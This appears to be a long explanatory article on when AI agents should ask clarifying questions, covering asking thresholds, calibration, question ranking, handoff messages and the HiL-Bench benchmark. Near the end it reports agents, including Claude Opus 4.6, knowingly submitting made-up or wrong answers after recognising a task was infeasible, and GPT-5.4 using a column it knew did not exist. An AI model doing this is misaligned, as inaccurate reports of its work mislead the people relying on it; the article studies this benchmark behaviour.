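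People seem to weigh questions roughly this way too. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people how likely they would be to ask or act in various scenarios. In one, a friend in a small kitchen wants a pot "from the cabinet", and there are one, two or three cabinets. In another, with higher stakes, a mistake means breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. On a 100-point scale, ratings for asking rose by about 20 points once there was any ambiguity, but didn't rise further with more ambiguity. A threshold would produce this pattern, because a person already above it has no more reason to ask when the uncertainty grows. Ratings for acting directly kept falling, though, so a threshold isn't the whole explanation.

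Higher stakes raised the rating for asking by only about 4.5 points. Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the pattern by expected regret, the amount a person expects to lose by acting now instead of with full information. Expected regret equals the value of a question whose answer would remove all uncertainty. For the booking, it is 0.2 × 50, or 10.

### When the estimate of p is wrong

The rule can lead to the wrong decision if the agent misjudges the probability of a mistake. Suppose the real chance of a wrong date is 0.2, but the agent estimates 0.01 because it has overlooked that some people use "next Friday" for the day after tomorrow. It calculates an expected loss of 0.5 for proceeding and 1.05 for asking, so it proceeds. The real expected loss is 10 for proceeding and 2 for asking.

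An error in p does no harm if it leaves p on the same side of the threshold. An agent that put the chance of a mistake at 0.05 would be badly overconfident but would still ask. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed its own patches in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, it in effect put p at 0.27 on average, when it was really 0.65. If a mistake were fifty times as bad as a question, both figures would be above the threshold, and the agent should ask. If a mistake were only twice as bad, the threshold would be 0.56, and the overconfident agent would submit work that it should have asked about.

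When mistakes are serious, the threshold is so low that it is hard to tell whether p is above or below it. To check whether an agent's error rate on some kind of request is 1% or 3%, a builder needs several hundred recorded outcomes, since a hundred would contain only about one error or three. Stated confidence is also too coarse for this. If a model gives its confidence in steps of 5%, the two lowest chances of error it can express are 0 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.022, the agent asks at 95% confidence but not at 100%, so whether it asks can depend on how it rounds.

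### Rare errors and needless questions

The same calculation applies to a monitor's alarm, and the result depends on the base rate of bad turns. The smallest satisfaction classifier that Hancock and colleagues trained for their 2019 chatbot had a precision and recall of 0.84. If about 38% of the test turns were bad, it raised false alarms on about 10% of the good ones (61 of every 620).

Suppose the same classifier has the same recall and false alarm rate on a better chatbot, where only 5% of turns are bad.

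| Out of 1,000 turns | 38% of turns are bad | 5% of turns are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad turns it catches | 319 | 42 |
| False alarms | 61 | 93 |
| Precision | 84% | 31% |
| Share of unflagged turns that are bad | 9.8% | 0.9% |

More than two out of three alarms are now false. If the chatbot asks for feedback after every alarm, and the false alarms are independent of each other, a conversation with 20 good turns and no bad ones has an 87% chance of containing at least one needless question:

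1 − (1 − 0.098)²⁰ ≈ 0.87

Users now see "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" mostly after replies they had no problem with, even though the classifier hasn't become worse at telling good turns from bad.

Whether those questions are still worth asking depends on how bad a mistake would be. In small talk, L might be 2 and the threshold 0.56, so asking after an alarm made sense when 84% of alarms were right, but doesn't when only 31% are. With L at 50 and a threshold of 0.022, the agent should ask after every alarm in both cases. At the higher base rate, it should even check the turns without an alarm, because 9.8% of those are bad.

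A builder can correct a probability for a new base rate without retraining the classifier. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the correction is

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate)

A probability of 0.84 has odds of 5.25. Multiplying by 0.053 / 0.613 gives odds of 0.45, or a probability of 0.31, as in the table. To make this correction, someone has to check a sample of the new system's conversations and estimate how often it fails. The correction also assumes that errors look the same as before, which is often false. For example, the classifiers that Shi and colleagues trained on paid workers did little better than guessing on the public.

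### If nobody knows the costs

A builder rarely knows L or c. The traveller may be flying to a wedding or may not care which day they arrive, and two people can feel very differently about being asked the same question. Dong and colleagues assign a fixed penalty to each question and acknowledge that modelling the real burden on users remains an open problem. They call their method parameter-free because it has no confidence threshold to tune, but someone still has to set the penalty.

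Rough values of L and c are often enough, because the threshold depends on their ratio. With p at 0.2 and q at 0.9, the agent should ask if a wrong date is worse than about six questions, so the builder doesn't need to know whether it is as bad as thirty questions or three hundred.

A builder can also work out how much the agent could lose from a bad estimate of L. If the agent underestimates L by a factor of k, it wrongly stays silent only when p is below k times the true threshold, and the expected loss in each such case is at most (k − 1)c. For example, if L is really 50, an agent that uses 25 loses at most c each time, while one that uses 5 can lose up to 9c. If the agent overestimates L, it asks some needless questions, but loses at most c on each. A builder who is unsure of L should therefore overestimate it, as long as the questions don't become so frequent that people stop reading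 them.

An agent can also use an average in place of an unknown value, but it has to be the mean, not the typical value. If a wrong date causes a loss of 10 for nine travellers out of ten and 410 for the tenth, who misses the wedding, the mean loss is 50 and the threshold is 0.022. Using the typical loss of 10 would raise the threshold to 0.11, and the agent would take risks that are reasonable for most travellers but not for the whole group.

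A builder who doesn't estimate these numbers still makes an implicit judgement about them. An agent told to ask whenever its confidence is below 90% has an asking threshold of 0.1. If q is 0.9, that threshold is right only if a mistake is about eleven times as bad as a question. The agent also applies the same threshold to a seat preference and a non-refundable ticket. A builder can do better by sorting actions into a few groups, such as those that are free to undo, cost money to undo or can't be undone, and giving each group its own threshold.

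Users can also set the penalty for interrupting them. For the question-answering test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a word budget. A message carries no penalty up to a set length, and the penalty then rises steadily to 1 at twice that length. Users may be able to say how much they are willing to read and write even if they can't put a number on the burden of an interruption.

None of this replaces an approval request, however sure the agent is that the traveller would agree to the fee.

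### Choosing an error rate instead

A builder who can't quantify how bad a mistake would be may still be able to say how many mistakes are acceptable. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this called KnowNo. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a model's scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For example, a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" may see a plastic bowl and a metal one.

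To prepare KnowNo, the researchers choose an acceptable failure rate ε, such as 15%, and collect a calibration set of about 400 scenarios in which a person has marked the right action. For each scenario, a language model proposes four possible actions, and the harness adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each option. The scenario's score is 1 minus the probability of the right option, so a high score means that the model gave the right option a low probability.

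The next step is to sort the N scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 400 scenarios and an ε of 0.15, this is the 341st score. If that score is 0.9, the cutoff is 1 − 0.9, or 0.1. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.1. It acts if exactly one option is left, and otherwise asks a person to choose.

In the booking example, suppose the model gives the 16th a probability of 0.75, the 9th 0.2 and everything else less than 0.1. Both dates pass the cutoff, so the agent asks which Friday the traveller means. If the cutoff were 0.25, only the 16th would pass, and the agent would book it.

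The guarantee is that the set contains the right option with probability at least 1 − ε. It holds because a new scenario from the same source as the calibration set is equally likely to rank anywhere among the calibration scores, so its score exceeds the 341st of 400 at most 15% of the time. This probability is an average over possible calibration sets, but a builder has only one. Ren and colleagues therefore use a slightly stricter internal error rate, which makes the guarantee hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. For a task with several steps, they score the whole sequence by its worst step, so that ε applies to the entire task.

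KnowNo's guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but KnowNo then has to ask for help more often. GPT-3.5 had a strong bias towards the options labelled D and E, and KnowNo still reached its target with that model by asking for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

The researchers used real robots to compare KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options in order of probability until their combined probability passes a set level. They tuned the simpler method to match KnowNo's accuracy.

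| | Correct plans | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, simpler method | 76% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | Never |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo | 87% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks, simpler method | 87% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks, no help | 62% | Never |

KnowNo asked for help less often to reach the same accuracy, but in the food-sorting test the robot still needed help at some point in 92% of trials, with a target accuracy of only 75%. The scenarios were ambiguous by design, so ordinary requests might need fewer questions.

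The guarantee fails if new cases don't come from the same distribution as the calibration set. If a builder calibrates a booking agent on business travellers in March and then opens it to families in August, the 341st score no longer supports the guarantee, and nothing in the agent's behaviour will show this. The same happens if the builder changes the model without repeating the calibration. The guarantee also assumes that the person who answers chooses correctly. Even a correct plan can fail when the agent carries it out. The kitchen robot planned correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks.

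Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all scenarios. An agent could be almost always right on clear requests, wrong much more often on ambiguous ones, and still meet its target. Every failure also counts equally toward the allowed 15%, whether the agent puts a block on the wrong side of a bowl or metal in a microwave. A builder who cares about the difference needs a separate calibration set for the dangerous actions, which again requires judging how bad different mistakes are.

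### Mistakes that nobody can afford

As L grows, the asking threshold falls towards zero, so an agent facing a possible catastrophe should ask every time. Asking every time is safe, but the agent then never works alone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied whether such an agent can ever stop asking.

In Plaut and colleagues' model, an agent faces a long series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of all of them, so small risks add up. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe at each step has less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000 steps. The agent never observes these chances, so the mentor is its only source of information. The measure of the agent's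 performance is regret, which is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

The first result is negative. If the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, meaning it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides situations into many small regions, each with its own right action, so that the mentor's advice in one region reveals nothing about the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most regions, and even mild mistakes add up over enough steps.

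The second result is that the agent can become both safe and independent if certain conditions hold. What is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known family that is simple enough for standard methods to learn when mistakes are harmless. For some of these families, the situations also mustn't be too concentrated in a few places. The algorithm follows the policy that best fits the mentor's answers so far, and asks at random now and then to keep learning. It also asks whenever the situation is too different from any in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. Over time, both its regret and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero.

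That last condition doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. The agent asks because a situation is unfamiliar, which could help with confident mistakes like the 0.01 in the booking example. The agent asks if the records contain no case in which a person confirmed what "next Friday" means on a Wednesday, however high the model's confidence is.

The guarantee takes effect very slowly, though. The limit on the fraction of steps at which the agent asks for help depends on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is T^(−1/(4n+2)) after T steps. With one feature and a million steps, the limit is 10%. With ten features it is 72%, and the corresponding limit on regret is about 0.5. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent may do much better, but language models describe a situation with thousands of features. The result shows that an agent can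 become both safe and independent under these conditions, but a builder cannot use it to predict when that will happen.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's performance at each step doesn't depend on what it did earlier. Plaut and colleagues left open what happens when an action permanently changes the situations that follow, as deleting a database does. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) addresses that harder case.

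## Choosing the moment and the question

An agent that has decided to ask a person still has to choose when to ask and what to say. The booking agent could ask about the date at once, after looking up the flights, or just before it pays. The asking rule weighs the burden of a question against the harm of a mistake, but it doesn't account for how much work the agent has already based on a guess.

### When an answer still helps

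In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much an answer helps an agent at different points in a task. They used 84 tasks from three benchmarks, which cover short jobs with online tools, office work in a simulated company, and repairs to real software. Each task's instructions were missing the goal (such as the format of the result), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule the result must obey) or background context.

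The harness sent the agents the missing piece, which they could not ask for, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. In other runs, the agents had full instructions from the start or never got the missing piece. The experiment included over 6,000 runs with four models. Each model tried each task three times per condition, and the scores below are the share of model and task pairs with at least one success.

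| Missing piece (number of pairs) | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools, goal (18) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Online tools, input (28) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Office work, goal (65) | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Office work, input (50) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Code repair, goal (21) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
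| Code repair, constraint (31) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Code repair, input (24) | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

With online tools, learning the goal 10% of the way through the task was almost as good as knowing it from the start. When agents learned it at 30%, the score dropped to 0.50, and by 70% learning it no longer helped. The benefit of learning a missing input declined more slowly, and it still helped a little at the midpoint. In one task, the agents had to query a customer database without knowing which table held the customers. They explored the tables and often found the right one, so their early work was useful even without the answer. Agents that didn't know the user wanted a CSV file produced JSON instead. When they learned the correct format at the midpoint, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions.

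Gulati and colleagues explain this by commitment, the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing piece:

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − commitment)

If eight of the booking agent's first ten actions depend on the date, an answer now is worth at most a fifth as much as it was at the start. The formula assumes the agent cannot undo those actions.

The full results don't support the abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than none at all. On code repair, all four kinds of information still helped at 70% and 90%. For example, the score was 0.68 with a constraint supplied at 90%, compared with 0.56 without it. One reason may be that an agent can rewrite code it has already written. Another is that models finished some code tasks in a single action, so the "late" message arrived at the same time as the early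 one. The clearest harm came from supplying an input late with online tools, where the score fell from 0.33 to 0.25, a difference of about two pairs out of 28.

All the groups are small. The drop from 0.78 to 0.39 for goals is a drop from 14 pairs to 7, and several of the pairs share a task. Some scores are higher than those with full instructions, which is probably noise, though a separate message may also be easier to notice than a detail in a long prompt. For office work, the timing of the goal made almost no difference. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that earlier answers tend to be better, but not that it is always too late to ask about a goal after 10% of the work.

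Late answers also waste work, even when they don't change the outcome. In the office tasks, when the answer came 90% of the way through a run, 22% of the actions before it did not appear in the runs with full instructions. When the answer came at 10%, there were no such extra actions. Some of the extra actions may have been useful exploration, so 22% is an upper limit on the waste.

### When models ask if left to themselves

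Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which three models could ask a simulated user questions during the office tasks. They warned the models in the prompt that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In sessions where a model asked, its first question came, on average, 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

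GPT-5.2 asked questions in half the sessions, and the researchers call it an over-clarifier. That rate isn't obviously too high, because every task was missing some information. They also conclude that all three models miss the best time to ask about goals. That may be true in general, but these sessions used the office tasks, where supplying the goal early didn't raise the success rate.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, even though GPT-5.2 asked questions more often. Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of the questions may matter more than their number. Their examples don't fit this explanation well, because GPT-5.2's questions were more specific (for instance, whether to use the fiscal or the calendar quarter) and Claude's were broader. The models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether quality matters more than number.

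A builder can sensibly let the agent look things up first, as long as this is quick and changes nothing, and have it ask before the first step that depends on the answer. The booking agent should read the ticket and check which flights exist, because this may answer the question or rule out one of the dates. If the date is still unclear, it should ask before comparing fares. A question about seats can wait until the agent knows which seats are free.

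### Ranking questions by what the answer would change

When several things are unclear, the agent has to decide which to ask about first. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, describe a user who wants help with settings on Ubuntu, an operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question, because the user can probably answer it and the answer will help. Asking about the make of the user's wifi card would be irrelevant. Asking whether the user runs one exact version on one type of processor would be too specific, because the agent would learn very little from a "no".

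Their method ranks questions by a simple form of the value of information:

value(question) = Σ P(answer | question) × usefulness(answer)

Suppose the traveller's request fits four flights. The agent gives a probability of 0.5 to the morning of the 16th, 0.3 to the evening of the 16th, and 0.1 each to the morning and evening of the 9th. A wrong date costs 50, as before, and a wrong time on the right date costs 5. If the agent doesn't ask, its best choice is the morning of the 16th, with an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 + 0.3 × 5 = 11.5. It can ask one of two questions:

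- "Which Friday?" If the answer is the 9th, the agent still has to guess the time, for an expected loss of 2.5. If it is the 16th, the expected loss is about 1.9. The average is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 1.875 = 2, so the question saves 9.5.
- "Morning or evening?" If the answer is morning, there is still a one in six chance of a wrong date, for an expected loss of about 8.3. If it is evening, the chance is one in four and the expected loss 12.5. The average is 10, so the question saves only 1.5.

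The agent should ask about the date. It could also ask about both in one message, which would save the whole 11.5 if the traveller answered both parts.

Rao and Daumé trained a neural network to estimate both parts of the formula from 77,097 posts on three technical help forums. For each new post, it ranked ten candidate questions that people had asked about similar posts. For 27.7% of 500 test posts, at least one of two experts considered its top question the best, compared with 17.5% for a random choice and 25.2% for a similar network that didn't use the formula. The gain was modest, and the differences between the networks were no longer significant when the researchers removed the question that someone had actually asked about each post.

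The experts rarely agreed on the best question, but one expert's favourite was nearly always acceptable to the other. An agent therefore doesn't need to find the best question, as long as it avoids useless ones. A builder who has records of what staff asked in similar cases could also draw candidate questions from them.

### The same idea for agents that use tools

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, apply this to requests that end in a tool call, such as changing a booking. A tool's specification lists the details it needs and often the values it accepts. Their system, SAGE-Agent, works as follows:

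1. A language model writes several possible tool calls and leaves unknown details blank.
2. Each call gets a score. A blank with n possible values counts as 1/n, and the system multiplies these together, so a call with two possible dates and two possible times scores 1/4.
3. The model proposes questions. Each one's value is how much the answer is expected to raise the chance that the best call is right, minus a penalty of 0.5 for every time the agent has already asked about the same detail.
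4. The agent asks the best question, uses the reply to rule out values and recalculates. It acts when one call is certain enough, when no question is worth asking, or when it reaches a limit on questions.

In tests with GPT-4o and simulated users, SAGE-Agent asked 1.39 questions per ambiguous request. An agent that had the tool specifications in its prompt but no such calculation asked 2.56 and got slightly fewer tool calls right (55.7% compared with 59.7%). But when nothing was missing from a request, SAGE-Agent still asked an average of 1.08 unnecessary questions, about half as many as the other agent.

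*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) starts from possible solutions instead. The model writes about 20 solutions that fit the request and five candidate questions, then works out how each question would be answered if each solution were the right one. The best question is the one that splits the solutions most evenly. When the model had to guess an animal, this method produced better questions than asking the model for a good one, though the advantage was much smaller with the more capable of the two models tested.

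The method treats all solutions as equally likely. A version that used the model's own probabilities did clearly worse, apparently because the model gave certain animals too high a probability.

These measures can disagree about which question to ask, even in the booking example:

| Question | Expected loss saved | Increase in the chance of the right flight | Uncertainty removed if all four flights are equally likely |
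|---|---|---|---|
| "Which Friday?" | 9.5 | 0.1 | 1 bit |
| "Morning or evening?" | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1 bit |

Suri's measure gives the question about the time a higher score because the time is less certain, while Kobalczyk's gives the two questions equal scores. Only the first column reflects that a wrong date is ten times as bad as a wrong time. A builder who uses either method where some mistakes are worse than others should therefore include the severity of each mistake in the score.

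*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) and *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) use related measures as rewards when training a model to ask clarifying questions.

### Open questions, options and stated assumptions

The agent can ask about the same gap in several ways.

| Form | In the booking case | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What day would you like to fly?" | The agent can't list the likely answers | The reply is as vague as the request |
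| Choice between options | "Do you mean Friday the 9th or Friday the 16th?" | There are only a few likely answers | The right answer isn't on the list |
| Stated assumption | "I'm taking next Friday to mean the 16th. Tell me if you meant the 9th." | One answer is very likely and a mistake is cheap to undo | The user doesn't notice |

A question with more possible answers can reveal more. If eight flights are equally likely, a yes-or-no question removes at most 1 bit of uncertainty, and a choice between four groups of flights removes up to 2 bits. Asking the traveller to choose from all eight removes 3 bits, but the traveller has to read the whole list. Kobalczyk and colleagues recommend questions that have a few possible answers and divide the solutions evenly among them.

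They also compared two kinds of question about what a program should do. One asked the user to confirm or reject a predicted result, and the other asked what the result should be. The second kind tended to produce more accurate programs. But a correct program supplied the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how hard the questions would be for people, who sometimes answer wrongly or don't know.

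A question that offers two dates is easier for the traveller to answer than an open one, and it shows why the agent is asking. The agent should still leave room for other answers, such as by adding "or another day?", just as the KnowNo robot always included an option for anything not on its list.

Stating an assumption requires the least effort from the user. To make the assumption easy to notice, the agent should put the uncertain detail first and name the alternative. A traveller who reads "I'll go ahead with your requested change to next Friday" can't tell that the agent has assumed anything. If a mistake would be serious, the agent should ask the user to confirm the assumption and wait for a reply before acting.

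### Why people give poor feedback

Even a well-chosen question can get a poor answer. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about what they do when a conversation with an AI system goes wrong. Most of them repeated or reworded the request, started again, or gave up and did the work themselves. From the interviews, the researchers identified four barriers to good feedback:

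- Common ground: the system loses track of the goal, so users have to keep explaining it.
- Verifiability: users can't easily check whether an answer is true or whether the system followed their correction.
- Communication: users struggle to describe what is wrong, and the system doesn't ask questions that would help. One participant said, "I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it".
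- Informativeness: the system does too much or too little, and users reply with too little detail, such as "try again".

Some of the less experienced participants hadn't known they could give feedback, and one pointed out that ChatGPT had never asked for it.

The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface meant to lower these barriers. Users could highlight part of an answer and comment on it, undo a step, compare two versions side by side, or ask the model to explain how it had used their feedback. They could also open a side conversation in which the model asked short questions to turn a vague complaint into a clear instruction. Twenty people did one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT.

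| Users' feedback | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Said what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Was clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

All the differences except the one in clear wording were statistically significant. But participants rated the finished text and their own productivity about the same with both systems, and nine of the 20 still felt the burden of giving the right feedback was on them. Longer feedback also isn't always better. Because FeedbackGPT offered all its features at once, it's unclear from the study which ones helped. The participants were mostly from technology companies and universities.

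The results still suggest how to write a feedback request. The agent should point to the part it is asking about, so that the user doesn't have to describe it. It should offer possible problems, as in "Is it the date or the time?", because people often find it easier to recognise a problem than to describe it. If the reply is vague, one short follow-up question may be more useful than a general request for more detail. The agent should also show what it changed, so that the user can see whether the feedback worked.

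### What a handoff message should contain

When the agent passes the conversation to a colleague, that person has to understand the situation without having taken part in it. The barrier of common ground then affects the colleague as well as the user. The business calls studied by Miah and colleagues ran to about 100 turns, far too many for the colleague to read while the user waits on the line.

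A handoff message for the booking case could be:

"The traveller has a ticket for Thursday 8 October and wants to move to the morning flight on Friday 16 October. She confirmed the date and time. I have not changed the booking or charged her. The airline's fee is $60, and she is asking for a waiver because her meeting was cancelled. I can't waive fees. Will you waive this one? The flight had three seats left at 14:10, and she is waiting in the chat."

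The message gives the user's goal, what the agent has and hasn't done, why it can't continue, and the decision it needs. It also separates what the traveller said from what the agent checked. The agent hasn't confirmed that the meeting was cancelled, so it presents the cancellation as her reason rather than as a fact. If the agent had written only "Customer is eligible for a waiver", the colleague would have had to investigate the claim or trust it.

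The time of the seat check matters because the number can change. The message should also include anything the agent has promised the user and any failed attempts the colleague might repeat. The full conversation and the booking record should be one click away, in case the summary is wrong. The agent should tell the traveller that a person is taking over and what that person already knows, so she doesn't start over.

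### Checking that the agent has understood the reply

A reply doesn't always settle the question. If the agent asks "Do you mean the 9th or the 16th?" and the traveller writes "yes", the reply rules out neither date. The agent can check for this by applying the reply to the list of possible values, as SAGE-Agent does. If one date remains, the agent can continue. If both remain, it has to ask again, preferably in a different form: "Your conference ends on Thursday the 15th. Would you like to fly the day after?" If no date remains, because the traveller has named a day without flights, the agent should explain the problem instead of choosing the nearest day.

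The asking rule still applies at this point. With the original booking figures, the chance of a wrong date after an average reply is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, just below the threshold of 0.022, so a second question isn't worthwhile. But most replies leave a higher or lower chance than this. After "the 16th" the chance is close to zero. After "yes" it is still 0.2, so the agent should ask again.

A penalty for repeated questions can stop an agent from asking again after an unclear reply. If the scores of SAGE-Agent's possible calls add up to 1, a question with two possible answers can raise the chance of the right call by at most 0.5. The penalty for asking about the same detail again is also 0.5, so the agent would never repeat such a question, however unclear the first reply was. A builder can avoid this by applying the penalty only when the earlier reply answered the question.

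When the reply seems clear, the agent should restate it in specific terms, such as "Friday 16 October, the 9:40 flight" rather than "Got it", so that the traveller can see what the agent understood. Sharma and colleagues also recommend that models confirm their understanding, and one of their participants complained of a model that apologised and then gave the same answer again. The agent doesn't have to wait for a reply each time, since that would add another question, but it should wait if the action is expensive or needs approval anyway.

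An agent may understand the reply and still carry on with its old plan. Sharma and colleagues cite experiments by Laban and colleagues in which models committed to early guesses and struggled to change course as users supplied more details. As a precaution, the harness can rewrite the whole request to include the answer, such as "Move the flight on Thursday 8 October to the morning of Friday 16 October", and have the agent plan again from that. The harness can then check the planned tool call against the rewritten request before the agent pays, and check the airline's record against the same request afterwards.

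## Testing whether an agent asks when it should

An agent can word its questions well but ask them at the wrong times. Ordinary benchmarks don't test for this, because they give the agent complete instructions and score only the result. Even if the instructions had a gap, an agent that guessed a missing date correctly would score the same as one that asked. To test whether an agent asks when it should, a benchmark builder has to remove some information from the task, give the agent someone to ask, and record its questions as well as its result.

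### Hiding information in a task

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, from the data company Scale AI, tests whether coding agents ask for help when they should. It has 300 tasks: 150 changes to real software and 150 questions that the agent answers by writing a database query. Annotators put three to five blockers into each task, 1,131 in total. About 42% are missing facts, as when a request to count "quick pit stops" doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguities, such as "countries in the Middle East", which people would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

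Most blockers appear only as the work proceeds. On the database questions, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it had access to the databases and 11% when it didn't. Gulati and colleagues found that answers tend to help most when they come early. However, an agent often has to investigate before it knows what to ask.

The annotators' rules require a blocker to be realistic, fit the existing task and prevent a correct result. It needs one exact answer, which the agent can't guess or find in its files. The answer to one blocker must not reveal the answer to another. These rules exclude common defaults, such as retrying a failed connection three times, because an experienced developer would guess them.

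The researchers then ran two checks on every task. The first required that models with no way to ask succeed at most 5% of the time, which shows that they can't avoid the blockers. The second required that at least one model succeed about 90% of the time when given all the answers, which shows that the task is otherwise manageable.

A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, plays the person who answers the agent's questions. It has a list of the task's blockers, and if a question targets one of them, it returns the stored answer. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Measured against human labels, it accepted questions with 97% precision and 91% recall, so it rejected about one good question in eleven. The researchers added more phrasings to the list for tasks where it often rejected good questions.

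### Scoring the questions

The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers the agent resolves. An agent that resolves 80% of the blockers with a precision of 8% scores only 14.5%.

The table shows the results for four models. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds.

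| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database questions** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software changes** | | | | | |
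| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

(The paper's text gives slightly different top scores for agents that must ask, 38% on databases and 12% on software.)

Every model did far worse when it had to ask, partly because one unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it would resolve all four in about 14% of runs. With three runs per task, it would do so at least once on about 36% of tasks, which is close to its actual 39.3%.

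The models also asked very different numbers of questions. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task. These tasks had about four blockers each, and a question can resolve only one, so the model's recall could not be much higher than 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task and found almost as many blockers as Claude with 4.5, but nearly two thirds of Gemini's questions were irrelevant.

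The software tasks were harder for all four models. The researchers suggest that models have learned so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill in missing information with a common solution instead of recognising that it is missing.

### How the models failed

The researchers had another language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs, and being able to ask made little difference. In one run, GPT-5.4 had information that a database column called "economic_resilience" did not exist, but used the column in its query anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro often stalled on database tasks when it had nobody to ask. When it could ask, it acted more often, but usually with the wrong query or details. Claude Opus 4.6 explored at length, using up to five times as many tokens as other models, and often never ran the query it needed.

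Scale's announcement of *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 45% of Claude's "alignment failures", where it pursued the wrong goal or made something up to finish the task, it recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. The paper's detailed results show that the 45% is 9 of 20 failures, all on database tasks, in runs where Claude had no way to ask anyone for help. It could still have reported that it had no valid answer.

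When Claude could ask, the figure was 8 of 20, or 40%. The other three models had rates between 29% and 35% in the same condition, but with so few failures the difference could easily be chance. Claude was the only model the researchers saw state outright that a task was infeasible. A harness could detect such statements and ask a person for help instead of accepting the answer that follows.

### Scores since the first release

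Models released soon afterwards did only slightly better. GPT-5.5 solved 29% of all tasks when it had to ask, with an Ask-F1 of 53%, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 27%, with an Ask-F1 of 42%. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026), a follow-up to the benchmark, still put the ceiling at around 30%.

By October 2026, Scale Labs' ranking listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67, Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32. The ranking doesn't label this score, but the older entries on HiL-Bench's own page match the share of tasks solved in at least one of three runs. If the new scores use the same measure, the best models now resolve every blocker in a task far more often than the best models did in the spring. At least some leading models no longer fail most of these tasks.

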